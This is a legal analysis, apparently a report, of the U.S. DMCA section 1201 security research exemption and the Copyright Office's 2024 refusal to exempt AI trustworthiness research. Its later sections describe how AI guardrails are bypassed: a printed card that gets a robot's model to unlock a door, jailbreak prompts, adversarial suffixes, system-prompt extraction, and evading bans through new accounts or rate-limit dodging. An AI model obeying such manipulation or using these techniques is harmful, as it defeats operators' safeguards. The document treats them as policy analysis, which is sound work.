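Under the exemption, a laboratory can decrypt the software on a home robot without asking the maker, but it needs permission to break a lock on the maker's servers. Unlike the buyer of a similar car, a passenger in a driverless taxi would need the operator's consent, because paying for a ride presumably does not count as acquiring the vehicle.

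### Good faith and a single purpose

The word "solely" occurs twice, once to limit the purpose of the circumvention and once in the definition of research. Researchers feared in 2018 that it might forbid publishing a paper, submitting work for peer review or teaching a class, but Temple said it did not. The word applies to the tester's purpose when she breaks the lock, and she may already intend to publish or teach the results. Her later conduct matters only as evidence of that purpose.

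NTIA urged the Office to delete "solely" in both 2018 and 2021. Perlmutter called the researchers' worries speculative and kept it.

Mixed motives are a more realistic problem. Suppose the laboratory decrypts its robot's firmware both to look for flaws and to replace a worn-out joint with one that the software blocks. The repair is not security research, so to be safe, the laboratory would also have to meet the terms of the exemption for repairing consumer devices.

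The exemption's text doesn't bar testers from making a profit, whereas the exemptions for preserving old software forbid "any purpose of direct or indirect commercial advantage". A security firm that sells its report could therefore qualify. A carmaker might dispute this, since the Auto Alliance argued in 2018 that removing "solely" and the limits on using the findings would allow commercial activities.

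The rule does not define "good faith" separately. The Justice Department gave examples of what falls outside it, such as looking for security holes to exploit for illicit gain or to extort money from the owners of devices or data. It added that calling such conduct research would not excuse it, and Temple agreed. The rule does not require a degree or a university post, so a hobbyist who carefully tests her own vacuum robot can qualify.

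The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) petitioned for an exemption to cover privacy research, and in 2021 both Perlmutter and NTIA concluded that the existing exemption already covered it if the researcher met the other conditions. A laboratory that meets those conditions may therefore break a lock to find out whether a robot's cameras expose a household's private life to outsiders. Whether it may do so to study harmful behaviour that involves no security flaw is a separate dispute, which reached the Office in 2024.

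### An environment designed to avoid harm

The 2015 text required a "controlled environment", and some researchers thought this might mean a laboratory. Felten and Halderman said the uncertainty often led them to avoid necessary work. They wanted to test voting machines and building systems in realistic surroundings, though not during an actual election.

Opponents recalled that everyone had agreed in 2015 that live testing was wrong. Consumers Union, which supported other parts of the request, warned that the condition might be especially important for safety. The Software Alliance argued that the wording already allowed work outside a laboratory if the researcher could limit the harm.

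The Justice Department said reducing risk may sometimes require testing in the real world. It suggested a clarification requiring "reasonable consideration for risks of harm", and would not have objected to removing the condition altogether. Temple deleted only the word "controlled" and called the deletion a technical clarification. The rule still refers to avoiding "any harm", which sounds stricter than the Justice Department's wording. But it also uses the words "designed to avoid", so a court could reasonably consider a tester's precautions and not treat every accident as proof of a violation.

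**A pacemaker in a consenting patient.** The 2015 ban on testing implants while patients are using them was removed along with the device list. Suppose a patient asks a laboratory to look for flaws in her implanted pacemaker. She presumably acquired it lawfully, and the text does not require the tester to be the person who acquired it. The obstacle is the requirement to avoid harm, which makes no exception for individuals who accept a risk.

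An experiment that could stop the pacemaker from pacing would almost certainly fall outside the exemption. A test that only records its wireless signals would be easier to defend, though the Office did not rule on this case in 2018. A separate exemption allows the patient, or someone acting for her, to break a digital lock to get her own readings. For most other purposes, the laboratory would be wiser to test a pacemaker that nobody is wearing.

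The exemption also no longer excludes tests on implants that a patient would use later. But a laboratory that bought a pump or pacemaker, altered its software and sold it back to a hospital would still struggle to show that it had designed the work to avoid harm.

**A car on a public road.** The 2015 wording excluded tests on public roads. Deleting "controlled" probably did not change this, since Temple regarded the deletion as a clarification. She also based her fair use analysis on researchers' assurances that they would not test a vehicle on a public road. Taking over a car's brakes in traffic would therefore very likely still not qualify for the exemption.

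A road the authorities have closed for the test is a much better setting. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a laboratory that decrypts a car's software in its garage and then watches the unaltered car in normal traffic. Watching adds little danger, but opponents could quote the researchers' assurances. This uncertainty is awkward for research on driverless cars, because a closed track cannot reproduce everything pedestrians and other drivers do.

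### Using and publishing the findings

The requirement to use findings "primarily" for security or safety also drew complaints in 2018. Some researchers feared that a court might read the word as "only", or that the requirement might stop them from telling people to throw away a hopelessly unsafe device. Temple called the first reading implausible and the second fear "farfetched". A warning not to use a product protects its users even if it doesn't improve the product.

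The rule still sets no waiting period before publication, although the Register commented on irresponsible disclosure in 2015. In 2018 the Auto Alliance repeated the carmakers' objection that criminals also learn from early publication. Felten and Halderman said coordinated disclosure would often avoid damage to a company's reputation.

Whether a tester may publish a flaw before the maker fixes it therefore depends on why and how she does so. If she reported a robot's weakness months ago and the maker ignored her, a public warning that advises users to disconnect it promotes the safety of "those who use such devices". Posting working attack code for a pacemaker on the day she finds the flaw would be very hard to describe that way. Many cases will fall between these two, such as when a maker has promised a fix but keeps postponing it.

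Under this condition, the definition of research also depends on how the tester uses the information after circumventing the lock. A maker could therefore argue that careless publication removed the protection from circumvention the tester carried out months earlier. "Solely" does not carry this risk, because Temple tied it to the tester's purpose at the time of circumvention. NTIA recommended deleting the condition in 2018 and 2021, and the Office refused both times.

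The ban on facilitating infringement raised a related fear that if a researcher published an honest account of a broken lock and a stranger used it to copy the software, the copying would count against the researcher. Temple explained that the condition concerns how the researcher herself uses and stores the information. A stranger's copying counts against her only if she would be liable for it under ordinary copyright law, for example because she contributed to it or encouraged it.

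Rapid7 and four other security companies proposed to forbid only information kept primarily to facilitate infringement. Temple refused because a researcher could then deliberately help infringers as a secondary aim. A robotics laboratory should therefore store decrypted firmware and models securely and publish only as much of the code as readers need to understand the flaw.

### Breaking another law

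In 2018, researchers asked the Office for the first time to remove the condition about other laws, and pointed out that courts disagreed about the meaning of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Opponents replied that if another law already forbids a test, section 1201 is not what prevents it. They also noted that Congress had put the same condition in section 1201(j).

The Justice Department was willing to drop the general condition but wanted to keep the reference to the computer crime statute, so that researchers would not mistake the exemption for permission to violate that statute. NTIA proposed a reminder that other laws still applied. Temple found no proof that the condition was preventing legitimate research and kept it.

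By 2021 the researchers had a better case. Halderman testified that a junior colleague had been discouraged from a project by fears that breaking some other law could trigger liability under section 1201. He and his co-petitioners argued that university researchers can't afford lawyers to check every privacy statute, state contract rule and obscure foreign law. Rapid7 proposed replacement text stating that a researcher who qualifies for the exemption may still be liable under other laws.

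The Justice Department changed its mind and now thought the condition could turn a minor or accidental breach of an unrelated law into serious liability under section 1201, and could bring in foreign laws that conflict with American standards. It supported Rapid7's text but asked for an added statement that the exemption is "not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability" under other laws.

Perlmutter accepted both proposals and gave considerable weight to the views of the Justice Department, which prosecutes computer crime. If decrypting a robot's software breaks a minor state rule, the state can still enforce that rule, but the violation no longer gives the maker a claim under section 1201. Researchers who bypass digital locks to investigate breaches of open-source licences don't have this protection, because their separate exemption still requires them to comply with applicable law.

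### Renewal to 2030

The current exemption runs until October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) reports that the Office reviewed 43 renewal petitions. In a notice of October 28, 2026, the Office announced that the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew meaningful opposition. If the Librarian agrees, the research exemption will continue unchanged until October 2030.

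If the disputed exemption for medical repair lapses, a hospital technician could still use the research exemption to correct a security flaw in an infusion pump, because that exemption's definition of research includes correcting flaws. She could not use it to break the pump's lock for an ordinary repair.

Blaze and Bellovin, two of the 2015 petitioners, described continuing work on voting systems in *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026). They gave the example of the Voting Village, an annual event at the DEF CON hacker conference where participants examine voting equipment and have found ways to exploit flaws in several systems then in use in the United States. In the previous three years, one of the two professors had received threats of litigation over his voting research. They also knew of software makers that had threatened journalists who reported on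 such research.

Michael Specter, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, tests voting machines and connected devices such as phones, home routers and printers. In his *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201* (2026), he noted that many government actions to protect consumers' privacy and security began with flaws that independent researchers had found. He cited a 2026 study by Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas as evidence that many researchers still face legal threats and that section 1201 remains a concern.

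The two petitions do not name the companies behind the threats or give the number of projects that the exemption made possible. Neither mentions robots or driverless cars.

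## Limits of the exemption process: tools, three-year terms and court challenges

The research exemption allows a tester to break a digital lock, but it doesn't cover selling her the tools to do so. It expires every three years, and manufacturers can challenge it in court or dispute the evidence for it when it comes up for renewal.

### Who may make and share the tools

The Librarian cannot lift the tool ban, as the U.S. Copyright Office (2021) noted in its final rule. A shop would therefore break the law by selling a laboratory a decryption kit designed for the laboratory's own robot, even though the laboratory may lawfully decrypt that robot's firmware.

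The better reading of the statute seems to be that an engineer may write her own decryption script if she shows it to nobody, although the research exemption doesn't mention tools. Under the statute, no person shall "manufacture, import, offer to the public, provide, or otherwise traffic in" such a tool. "Manufacture" alone would cover her, but "otherwise traffic in" suggests that the earlier verbs are also forms of trafficking. An exemption would also be nearly useless if its beneficiaries could not write their own scripts.

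Sharing the script is riskier. Giving it to a second laboratory that wants to check the first one's results looks very much like "providing" a tool. Section 1201(g), the permanent exemption for encryption research, allows a researcher to give her tool to collaborators and to people verifying her findings. The temporary exemptions contain nothing similar, so it is legally safer to describe the method and let the second laboratory write its own script. This makes it slower to check a claim that a robot is dangerous.

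Hiring a specialist raises a similar problem, because the tool ban also covers services. The research exemption can cover the specialist's own act of circumvention, but her paid service may still violate the ban. She would face less legal risk as a member of the research team who helps plan the test and study the results than as a contractor who unlocks robots for any customer. In 2017 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress let the Librarian authorise help from third parties acting at a user's direction, but the Librarian still lacks that power.

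General-purpose equipment, such as a chip reader or a debugging probe, has many ordinary engineering uses, so it should fall outside the ban unless the seller markets it for breaking locks. A product made to unlock one company's robots has no such defence, even if every buyer is a security researcher. Statutory damages can apply to each device, so a seller of a thousand units could face up to $2.5 million if a court counted every one.

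A tester who can't build a tool can recruit someone who can, buy general-purpose equipment, ask the maker for access or run only tests that don't bypass the locks. She might also ask an AI coding model to help write a script. A general-purpose model isn't designed primarily for circumvention, but the script it produces might be, and it is unclear whether the model's developer would then have "provided" a tool. If a government agency hires her to examine the robot, the permanent exemption for government work also lifts the tool ban.

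### Publishing code, and the First Amendment

The legal risk of publishing a tester's code depends largely on what the code does. A program that makes the robot's hand close too hard demonstrates a flaw without giving access to any copyrighted work, so the tool ban should not normally apply to it. A program that extracts the encrypted firmware from any robot of the same model is much more likely to count as a circumvention tool, and posting it online offers it to the public.

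In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court ruled against a hacker magazine that had published DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs. The court upheld an order barring the magazine from posting the program or knowingly linking to copies elsewhere. It accepted that code is speech but held that Congress could regulate what the code does when someone runs it.

*Green v. Department of Justice* tested the limits of that reasoning. Matthew Green, one of the petitioners for the research exemption in 2015 and 2018, wanted to publish an academic book on security research with example code that could get past locks. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, wanted to sell a device for saving and editing encrypted high-definition video and to publish its code. EFF helped them sue in 2016.

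In 2022 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to block enforcement against either man while the case continued. The government had said it did not read the tool ban as covering Green's book, so he had little reason to fear prosecution. The court held that the law targets what Huang's code does, not any message it conveys. Courts apply a less demanding First Amendment test to such laws, and the D.C. Circuit thought this one would probably pass.

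The plaintiffs then dropped the claims about their own projects and argued that the law was invalid on its face. They said it suppressed too much fair use, and that the triennial rulemaking amounted to censorship because people had to ask permission before they could speak. In August 2024 the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments.

A tester can still argue that the law is unconstitutional as applied to her project, but she would have to litigate that case herself. The government's concession about Green's book should reassure academics who want to print short code examples. But it came from the government and concerned one book, so a robot maker could still sue over a different publication.

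### What three-year terms cost

An exemption lapses if nobody petitions to renew it. This happened in 2024 to an exemption that let players with physical disabilities break locks on video games to use alternative controllers. The Librarian can also narrow an exemption from one round to the next. In 2012 the Librarian stopped allowing people to unlock newly bought mobile phones for use on other networks, and Congress restored that permission by law in 2014.

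In *Unbalanced Interests*, Weinberg (2026) tried to compare the cost of this process with what copyright owners gain from the ban on circumvention. He counted the participants in the 2024 round, sorted them by type and financial interest, and reviewed the lawsuits that included a claim under the ban. He runs a centre on innovation law at New York University and has petitioned for an exemption himself, so he knows the process well but isn't neutral.

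Weinberg counted 96 participants, who together submitted more than 1,000 pages. Seventy-eight participants supported exemptions and 18 opposed them. Only 16 of the supporters had a direct financial interest in the outcome, compared with 16 of the 18 opponents. Most supporters were academics, nonprofit groups or private individuals, and many relied on free help from law school clinics. He roughly estimated that participants spent "thousands" of hours per round, but he did not collect time records. The estimate excludes time spent by the Office's own staff.

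The work of seeking an exemption accumulates over successive rounds. Supporters of one exemption, for using film clips in documentaries and parodies, filed comments in every round from 2010 to 2021. Supporters and opponents together submitted more than 1,200 pages, from over 70 organisations, companies and individuals.

A petition with popular support can fail if the petitioner drops out. In the 2021 round, FloSports, a sports streaming company, asked for an exemption to record live events but submitted nothing when the Office later called for full comments. The Free Software Foundation did file a comment, with 230 other signatories, but the Office found the proposal "insufficiently clear" and did not investigate further. For a small robotics laboratory, a good idea in a short petition won't be enough unless somebody has time to defend it for a year.

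Weinberg found 34 lawsuits that included a claim for breaking a lock:

| Subject of the lawsuit | Number |
|---|---|
| Unlicensed use of engineering software | 8 |
| Unauthorised use of photographs | 4 |
| Video games, mostly cheating software | 6 |
| Unauthorised retransmission of television | 1 |
| Disputes with little or no connection to the ban's purpose | 15 |

He judged only the 12 software and photograph cases to be close to what Congress had in mind in 1998. All 12 also alleged ordinary copyright infringement, so the owners could have sued without section 1201. The design software maker Dassault Systèmes brought five or six of them (the study gives both numbers). The period covered begins in October 2018 in the study's text but in October 2021 in the appendix title.

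None of the lawsuits he describes was against a security researcher. That is somewhat reassuring for testers, but court records do not show abandoned projects or threats like those made over voting research.

The same gap weakens the study's case against the ban. If the law deters piracy, few people will break locks and there will be few lawsuits. Copyright owners usually defend section 1201 on this basis, and argue that legal protection for locks made streaming and rentals worth offering. A count of lawsuits can't measure that benefit. It does suggest that owners seldom need the ban to win in court, and it provides no evidence that locks on robot or car software serve the same purpose as locks on films. Weinberg also left out the tool ban's effects on lawful users, so the total burden may be larger than he calculated.

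The Office defended the process in its 2017 report to Congress, saying it could look for facts independently but would mostly rely on supporters of an exemption, "who are usually in the best position to provide" the evidence. That is reasonable for security testing, where researchers know better than copyright lawyers which locks stop them. Weinberg welcomed the Office's simpler renewal procedure and has benefited from it. In *Keep 3D Printers Unlocked (2026)*, he reported that nobody had opposed his request to renew the exemption for using other companies' materials in 3D printers.

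He offers Congress four options:

- repeal the ban on circumvention;
- apply it only when the person who breaks the lock also infringes copyright;
- let the Office renew exemptions without waiting for a petition;
- pay public interest groups and academics to take part.

The second option would help testers most, short of ending the ban, because research that qualifies as fair use would no longer need an exemption, though a tester might still have to prove fair use to a judge. Automatic renewal is a smaller change. By his count, it would have cut the number of participants in 2024 from 96 to 63, and it would have kept the exemption for disabled players from lapsing through neglect. But neither change would let anyone supply circumvention tools unless Congress also amended the tool ban.

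### The fight over medical device repair

The longest legal dispute over a recent exemption concerns medical devices. In 2021 the Librarian first allowed people to break the locks on these devices to diagnose, maintain or repair them. According to TechNation, a magazine for hospital technicians, opponents said the repairs were commercial, would harm the market for devices, might endanger patients and cybersecurity, and would make it harder for manufacturers to meet their regulatory duties.

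Two industry groups, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance and AdvaMed, sued the Library of Congress in 2022. The courts first had to decide whether anyone could challenge an exemption at all. The trial court held in 2023 that the Library had sovereign immunity, which protects government bodies from lawsuits they have not agreed to face. The D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in June 2024, holding that courts can review these exemptions under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned federal rules.

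On September 1, 2026, the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of the manufacturers' challenge to the exemption itself, *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress*. The court ruled that using the software and data to repair medical devices is fair use, Law360 reported in *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software*.

The ruling should also help security researchers, because their exemption rests on fair use too. If a company that repairs scanners for money can rely on fair use, a laboratory that studies a scanner's software for safety flaws should have at least as strong a claim. Under the 2024 decision, people who are refused an exemption should in principle be able to ask a court to review the refusal. But a judge who found the Office's reasoning poor might only tell the Office to reconsider.

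The victory secured the repair exemption only briefly. Eight weeks later, in its October notice, the Office sent this exemption alone through the full rulemaking. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), published in Gayed's newsletter for investors, describes the petitions and comments. Eight petitioners asked for renewal, though the Office disregarded one petition because it was only two sentences long. One comment supported renewal and four opposed it. The opponents included AdvaMed, the device maker Philips, and a coalition of film, music and video game companies.

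AdvaMed submitted sworn statements from device executives and argued that the software used to service a machine is a different work from the software that runs it in the clinic, has its own locks and is sold or licensed separately. If so, breaking the lock on the service software could damage an existing market, which matters to fair use and to the Librarian's decision. The Office wrote that this evidence "may cast uncertainty on the current reliability of the existing administrative record".

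Repair companies said hospitals would suffer without the exemption. Trimedx, which services hospital equipment, described a case where locks meant it had to either pay the manufacturer's inflated prices or leave a device out of use.

The court's ruling and the Office's decision are compatible because the court reviewed an exemption that the Librarian had already adopted, while the Office must decide whether people will need one from 2027 to 2030. The Office can consider new evidence, so a manufacturer that loses in court can return to the Office a few weeks later with better evidence.

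A robot maker could try the same approach against the research exemption. The evidence for that exemption dates mostly from 2015 and 2018, when the Office considered control code that nobody sold separately from the machine. If a maker started licensing its on-board model to other companies, or selling approved laboratories access to a test version, it could submit sworn statements about a market that did not exist in 2018 and argue that unlocking the model would harm that market.

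An objection doesn't necessarily prevent an exemption from being renewed. In the current round, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, raised concerns about the vehicle repair exemption, and the Office still intends to renew it. Opponents have to supply specific new evidence, as AdvaMed did. The research exemption is set for renewal until 2030, so opponents should get their next chance to challenge it in 2029. Researchers would do well to collect evidence before then, including examples of robot tests that depended on the exemption.

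### The ten classes now under review

The current round drew 25 petitions for new or expanded exemptions, up from 11 in the previous one. The Office grouped them, together with the disputed medical repair exemption, into ten classes. Gayed identifies six:

- captioning;
- disc playback;
- unlocking smart televisions to remove software that recognises what people are watching;
- two classes on video games;
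- repair, with medical devices in Class 8(b).

None of these six is about security testing, AI or robots. He does not name the other four in his account, so they could include a security or AI proposal. The television class comes closest to a tester's concerns because it involves devices that monitor their owners, but its purpose is to remove the software. The repair class might help a laboratory that needs to fix a robot, depending on which products it covers.

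Van der Sar's *Funimation Shutdown Fuels Push for DMCA Exemption to Legally Rip Anime Content* describes another proposal, which would let owners of DVDs and Blu-ray discs make replacement copies for personal use. The proposal may belong to the disc class or form its own class.

The October notice mentions AI when it discusses an existing exemption for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works. In reply to a publishers' association, the Office agreed that this exemption permits breaking digital locks to compile data for training AI models. The exemption applies only to academic researchers at nonprofit institutions, within strict limits, and does not cover testing a finished model. In 2024 the Office refused a separate request to exempt AI trustworthiness research.

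Supporters' first comments on the ten classes are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' comments on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. The U.S. Copyright Office accepts up to 25 pages per class from each participant, or a short comment of up to 5,000 characters, plus video and other evidence. The deadline for new petitions passed in August, so a laboratory that wants an exemption written for robots will probably have to wait until 2029 to petition and until October 2030 for a rule, unless one of the current proposals covers its work.

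### A bill to change who decides

Congress may change who runs the process before then. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed H.R. 6028, the Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act, by voice vote (Mullin, 2026, *Congress Just Rushed Through a Disastrous Copyright Office Overhaul*, EFF). According to the version of Mullin's article on Techdirt's *copyright office* page, the bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Copyright Office and transfer several powers directly to the Register. The president would appoint the Register, with Senate confirmation. EFF urged the Senate to reject the bill, arguing that it would make the Office more political and weaken the few checks on it.

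The bill does not appear to have become law by November. The Office's page on the current round, which includes a November 2 correction, still describes the Librarian as the official who adopts exemptions.

If the bill passes and gives that power to the Register, most decisions would probably be the same. Weinberg found only one case where a Librarian overruled the Register's recommendation, in 2010, when the Librarian let blind readers break locks on e-books to have the text read aloud. But the Librarian could no longer grant an exemption that the Register had turned down. Who serves as Register would also matter more to testers, because the fifth statutory factor is so open-ended.

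## Whether testing an AI's behaviour counts as security research

The research exemption lets a laboratory decrypt a robot's software only to look for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and many questions about robots don't clearly fit those words. Security covers whether an outsider can take over the robot, while safety covers whether an ordinary request can make it do something dangerous, and bias covers whether it treats some people worse than others. In 2024 researchers and companies asked for a separate exemption for AI testing that goes beyond security, and the Register refused. Her reasons concerned chatbots and image generators on company servers, and they apply rather poorly to a robot with an encrypted model inside it.

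### Security, safety and bias

Someone who breaks into a robot over Bluetooth and moves its arm has exploited a security flaw under any definition. The case is harder when a stranger holds a card up to the robot's camera, printed with an instruction to unlock the front door, and the on-board model obeys. She hasn't guessed a password or altered any code, but she has taken control of a machine that isn't hers. In a 2024 letter to the Copyright Office, the Justice Department listed "the vulnerability of AI systems to manipulation and misuse" among the subjects of AI red-teaming. A court would probably consider the robot's obedience to the card a security vulnerability too.

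Whether testing for safety faults counts is less certain. Suppose a guest asks the robot to pass her a knife quickly, and it swings the knife at her blade first, though nobody has attacked the robot. The Office's broad description of security research in 2015 would cover this fault, but the current rule is ambiguous. It requires the tester to use her findings to promote "security or safety", which makes safety a proper aim but also makes the word's absence from the definition look deliberate. A careful laboratory would point out that a malicious guest could deliberately ask for the knife in the same words, which makes the fault look more like an ordinary vulnerability.

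A robot that fetches drinks more slowly for people with foreign accents is unfair, but calling this a security flaw would be a stretch. If the robot also tends to miss those people's shouts of "stop", the bias can injure somebody, and the laboratory can make the same argument as for the knife. HackerOne drew roughly this line in 2024, when it told the Office that the existing exemption should protect research on the safety of AI systems and their users, but described racial discrimination in housing or financial decisions as a non-security issue. The Justice Department thought the exemption covered many kinds of research on the "security and integrity" of AI models, but might not cover research outside security.

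The definition of security research becomes important when a laboratory has to bypass a digital lock to test a robot, but it doesn't matter if the laboratory only talks to the robot and watches what it does.

### The 2024 request

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition, which asked for access to "copyrighted generative AI models, solely for the purpose of researching biases". He proposed no regulatory text, filed no opening comment and did not appear at the hearing, so others made most of the case. The Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, joined HackerOne and the policy firm OpenPolicy in asking for a much broader exemption, covering what they eventually called AI trustworthiness research on any kind of AI system. The Council's draft defined this as good-faith testing for "bias, discrimination, infringement, or harmful outputs". A robot hitting someone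 might count as a harmful output, although the supporters' examples were mostly text and images.

Academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford supported the request. They cited an open letter in which more than 350 researchers warned that account suspensions and legal reprisals discouraged independent testing. Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section also wrote to stress the value of the research.

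The opponents were mostly from the entertainment industry. They included the bodies that license the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, a coalition of film, music, video game and news publishers, and ACT, an association of app developers. The transcript in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024) shows that the two sides had very different ideas of what the exemption would do. Steven Englund, who represented the publishers' coalition, said an exemption for all AI would cover a "tremendous range of things", including streaming services, fraud prevention and autonomous vehicles. Morgan Reed of ACT asked whether the supporters wanted to stop companies from blocking unknown hackers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council answered that the exemption would not forbid companies from suspending accounts.

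The opponents' best argument was that nobody had identified a digital lock that the researchers needed to circumvent. David Taylor, representing the DVD licensing body, said the only way he knew to circumvent a password was a brute-force attack, trying huge numbers of passwords until one works. The researchers had not proposed to do that. Taylor thought the researchers' real problem was companies' terms of use, which a copyright exemption cannot change.

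In advice published by the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA supported the exemption but accepted part of Taylor's argument. It concluded that account requirements and rate limits, which cap how often a user may send requests, probably aren't access controls, but it thought some guardrails were. NTIA also wanted to drop the usual requirement that testers lawfully acquire the machine or get its operator's permission, because researchers who test someone else's chatbot typically do neither. It added in a note that this might not be an issue when AI models run on local hardware.

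### Why the Register refused

In the U.S. Copyright Office's October 2024 recommendation, Shira Perlmutter, then Register of Copyrights, opposed the exemption, although she called the research valuable and probably noninfringing.

Perlmutter first narrowed the class. The supporters' wording would have covered any device with an AI system on it, but their evidence was about online services such as ChatGPT and Midjourney. They cited no research on AI built into devices. They did cite work on models that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 2, but didn't show that section 1201 had hindered it. According to one of their own papers, independent testers favoured Meta's models because they could red-team them on their own computers without the risk of having an account closed. She therefore considered only generative AI systems that people use over the internet, tested without the provider's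 permission.

She accepted that copyright probably protects some of the programs in those systems. She thought it unclear whether testing them would otherwise infringe copyright, but if it would, she considered that all four fair use factors favoured the researchers. However, the record contained little information about which works they reached. Someone typing into a chatbot may never gain access to the model itself, because other programs pass the messages back and forth.

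An exemption from section 1201 would not stop a provider that dislikes a study from closing the researcher's account, limiting her purchases, changing the model partway through or refusing to say which model she is using. Two of the supporters' own examples involved blocked accounts. One team, studying prompts that defeat guardrails, left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Nothing in the team's paper suggested that the researchers would have bypassed a technical lock if the law had allowed it. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, who was studying whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts and finished the work, and there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under section 1201.

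Perlmutter found that hardly any of the researchers' techniques were likely to count as circumvention, meaning getting past a lock. NTIA agreed with her on most of the techniques.

| Technique | The Register's view | NTIA's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | Not circumvention, because the login details are valid | Not circumvention |
| Waiting between requests to stay under a rate limit | Closer to obeying the limit than breaking it | Outside section 1201 |
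| Switching internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | Probably not circumvention | Outside section 1201 |
| Jailbreak prompts, worded to get past guardrails | Unlikely to be circumvention | Sometimes circumvention |
| Fine-tuning, extra training that can weaken guardrails | Unlikely to be circumvention | No view given |
| Hacking the login system | Could be circumvention | Could be circumvention |

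On accounts, she followed most of the district courts that had considered the question. They had held that entering a valid password does not bypass the password check, even if the user was not supposed to have the password. NTIA warned that the opposite view would turn ordinary disputes between websites and their users into section 1201 cases, possibly with criminal penalties.

She found guardrails harder to classify. She described three kinds: separate filters that check requests and answers, hidden instructions added to each request (the system prompt), and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. In her view, none of them is an access control, because a user needs no password, process or treatment to get an answer, and a nearly infinite variety of requests passes through. The line between what guardrails block and what they allow is also blurred. In one study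 she cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even without an attack. In an Nvidia test of 200 sample requests, the guardrails blocked 97–99% of the harmful ones but also 2–5% of the helpful ones.

She added that even if guardrails were access controls, a jailbreak prompt would not seem to circumvent them, because the system handles it like any other prompt. The closest example to ordinary circumvention was an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently random text that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. She doubted that even this bypassed the model's training any more than clever wording does.

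NTIA's counterexample was a prompt that makes a model reveal its system prompt. Copyright may protect those instructions, the model's training normally keeps users from seeing them, and the researcher gets them by defeating that training. This seems a fair point, but Perlmutter replied only that jailbreak prompts, as the record described them, were unlikely to be circumvention.

NTIA and Perlmutter disagreed about whether there was enough evidence that section 1201 deterred research. NTIA gave weight to academics' statements that the law frightened researchers. It also argued that user agreements could not explain all the fear, because breaching one may carry a lower penalty than violating section 1201. Perlmutter wanted concrete cases. She said supporters didn't necessarily need to produce a threatening letter, but without an example of an abandoned project, she couldn't conclude that the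 ban was likely to hold back research it probably didn't cover. She also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that people needed one.

The Office was less strict in 2015, when it accepted testimony from researchers who had avoided work because their lawyers advised against it. But those researchers wanted to extract encrypted firmware, so they had an obvious reason to fear the statute.

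### Why the refusal was a partial win

The Hacking Policy Council had asked the Office for "an affirmative declaration" if it thought the measures in question were not access controls. The supporters lost the exemption but got most of that declaration, and they can now quote the Register's view that section 1201 does not inhibit the prompting, fine-tuning and new accounts they described. The finding on prompts is the most useful part for a robotics laboratory, because it should also cover someone who uses prompts to get a robot past its guardrails.

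Perlmutter added that her finding on accounts was "not an approval of this conduct". A researcher who opens a new account after a ban may still be breaching a contract or breaking another law.

The recommendation doesn't bind a court. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive. Perlmutter's reasoning is detailed, and her discussion of accounts follows existing case law, so a judge would probably take it seriously. But she repeatedly limited her conclusions to the record before her, which she called thin in places, and a company with better evidence could ask a judge to disagree.

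The Register's opinion might also help a tester who loses a lawsuit. A court may reduce damages for someone who had no reason to know they were breaking the law, and a tester who relied on the published opinion would have a good claim to that reduction. This is an inference from the statute, and no court has held it.

NTIA had asked the Register, if she refused a new exemption, to read the existing research exemption as covering at least some trustworthiness research, since a biased or harmful output might itself be a "security flaw or vulnerability". Perlmutter declined because nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and the evidence might not have supported an expansion. She also noted that the exemption requires a lawfully acquired machine or permission, so the new reading probably wouldn't have helped people testing online services. She did not say that NTIA's reading was wrong,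 so a laboratory that has bought its robot, and therefore meets the acquisition condition, can still make NTIA's argument in court.

Perlmutter thought that other government agencies might have the authority to support AI research, and that "this is an area where Congress may wish to act". She also invited supporters to return in the next rulemaking if they could show that section 1201 was hindering the research.

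### What the SerpApi rulings add

In lawsuits about copying search results, two federal judges have since considered what counts as an access control. SerpApi, a Texas company, collects Google's results automatically and sells them. In January 2025 Google introduced SearchGuard, which sends a small test to unfamiliar visitors. An ordinary browser passes without its user noticing, but most automated programs fail. Google sued under section 1201, alleging that SerpApi disguised its programs as people and shared one browser's solved test with others.

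On July 20, 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in California dismissed Google's DMCA suit against SerpApi, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026). Under the DMCA, an access control must protect a copyrighted work, and by Google's own account, many results pages contained nothing copyrighted. Some pages included licensed images, but the statute also requires an access control to operate with the copyright owner's authority, and Google had not shown that the images' owners had given it. Google amended its complaint over the licensed material, and the judge dismissed it again on November 9, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026). Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she gave Google another 21 days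 to amend.

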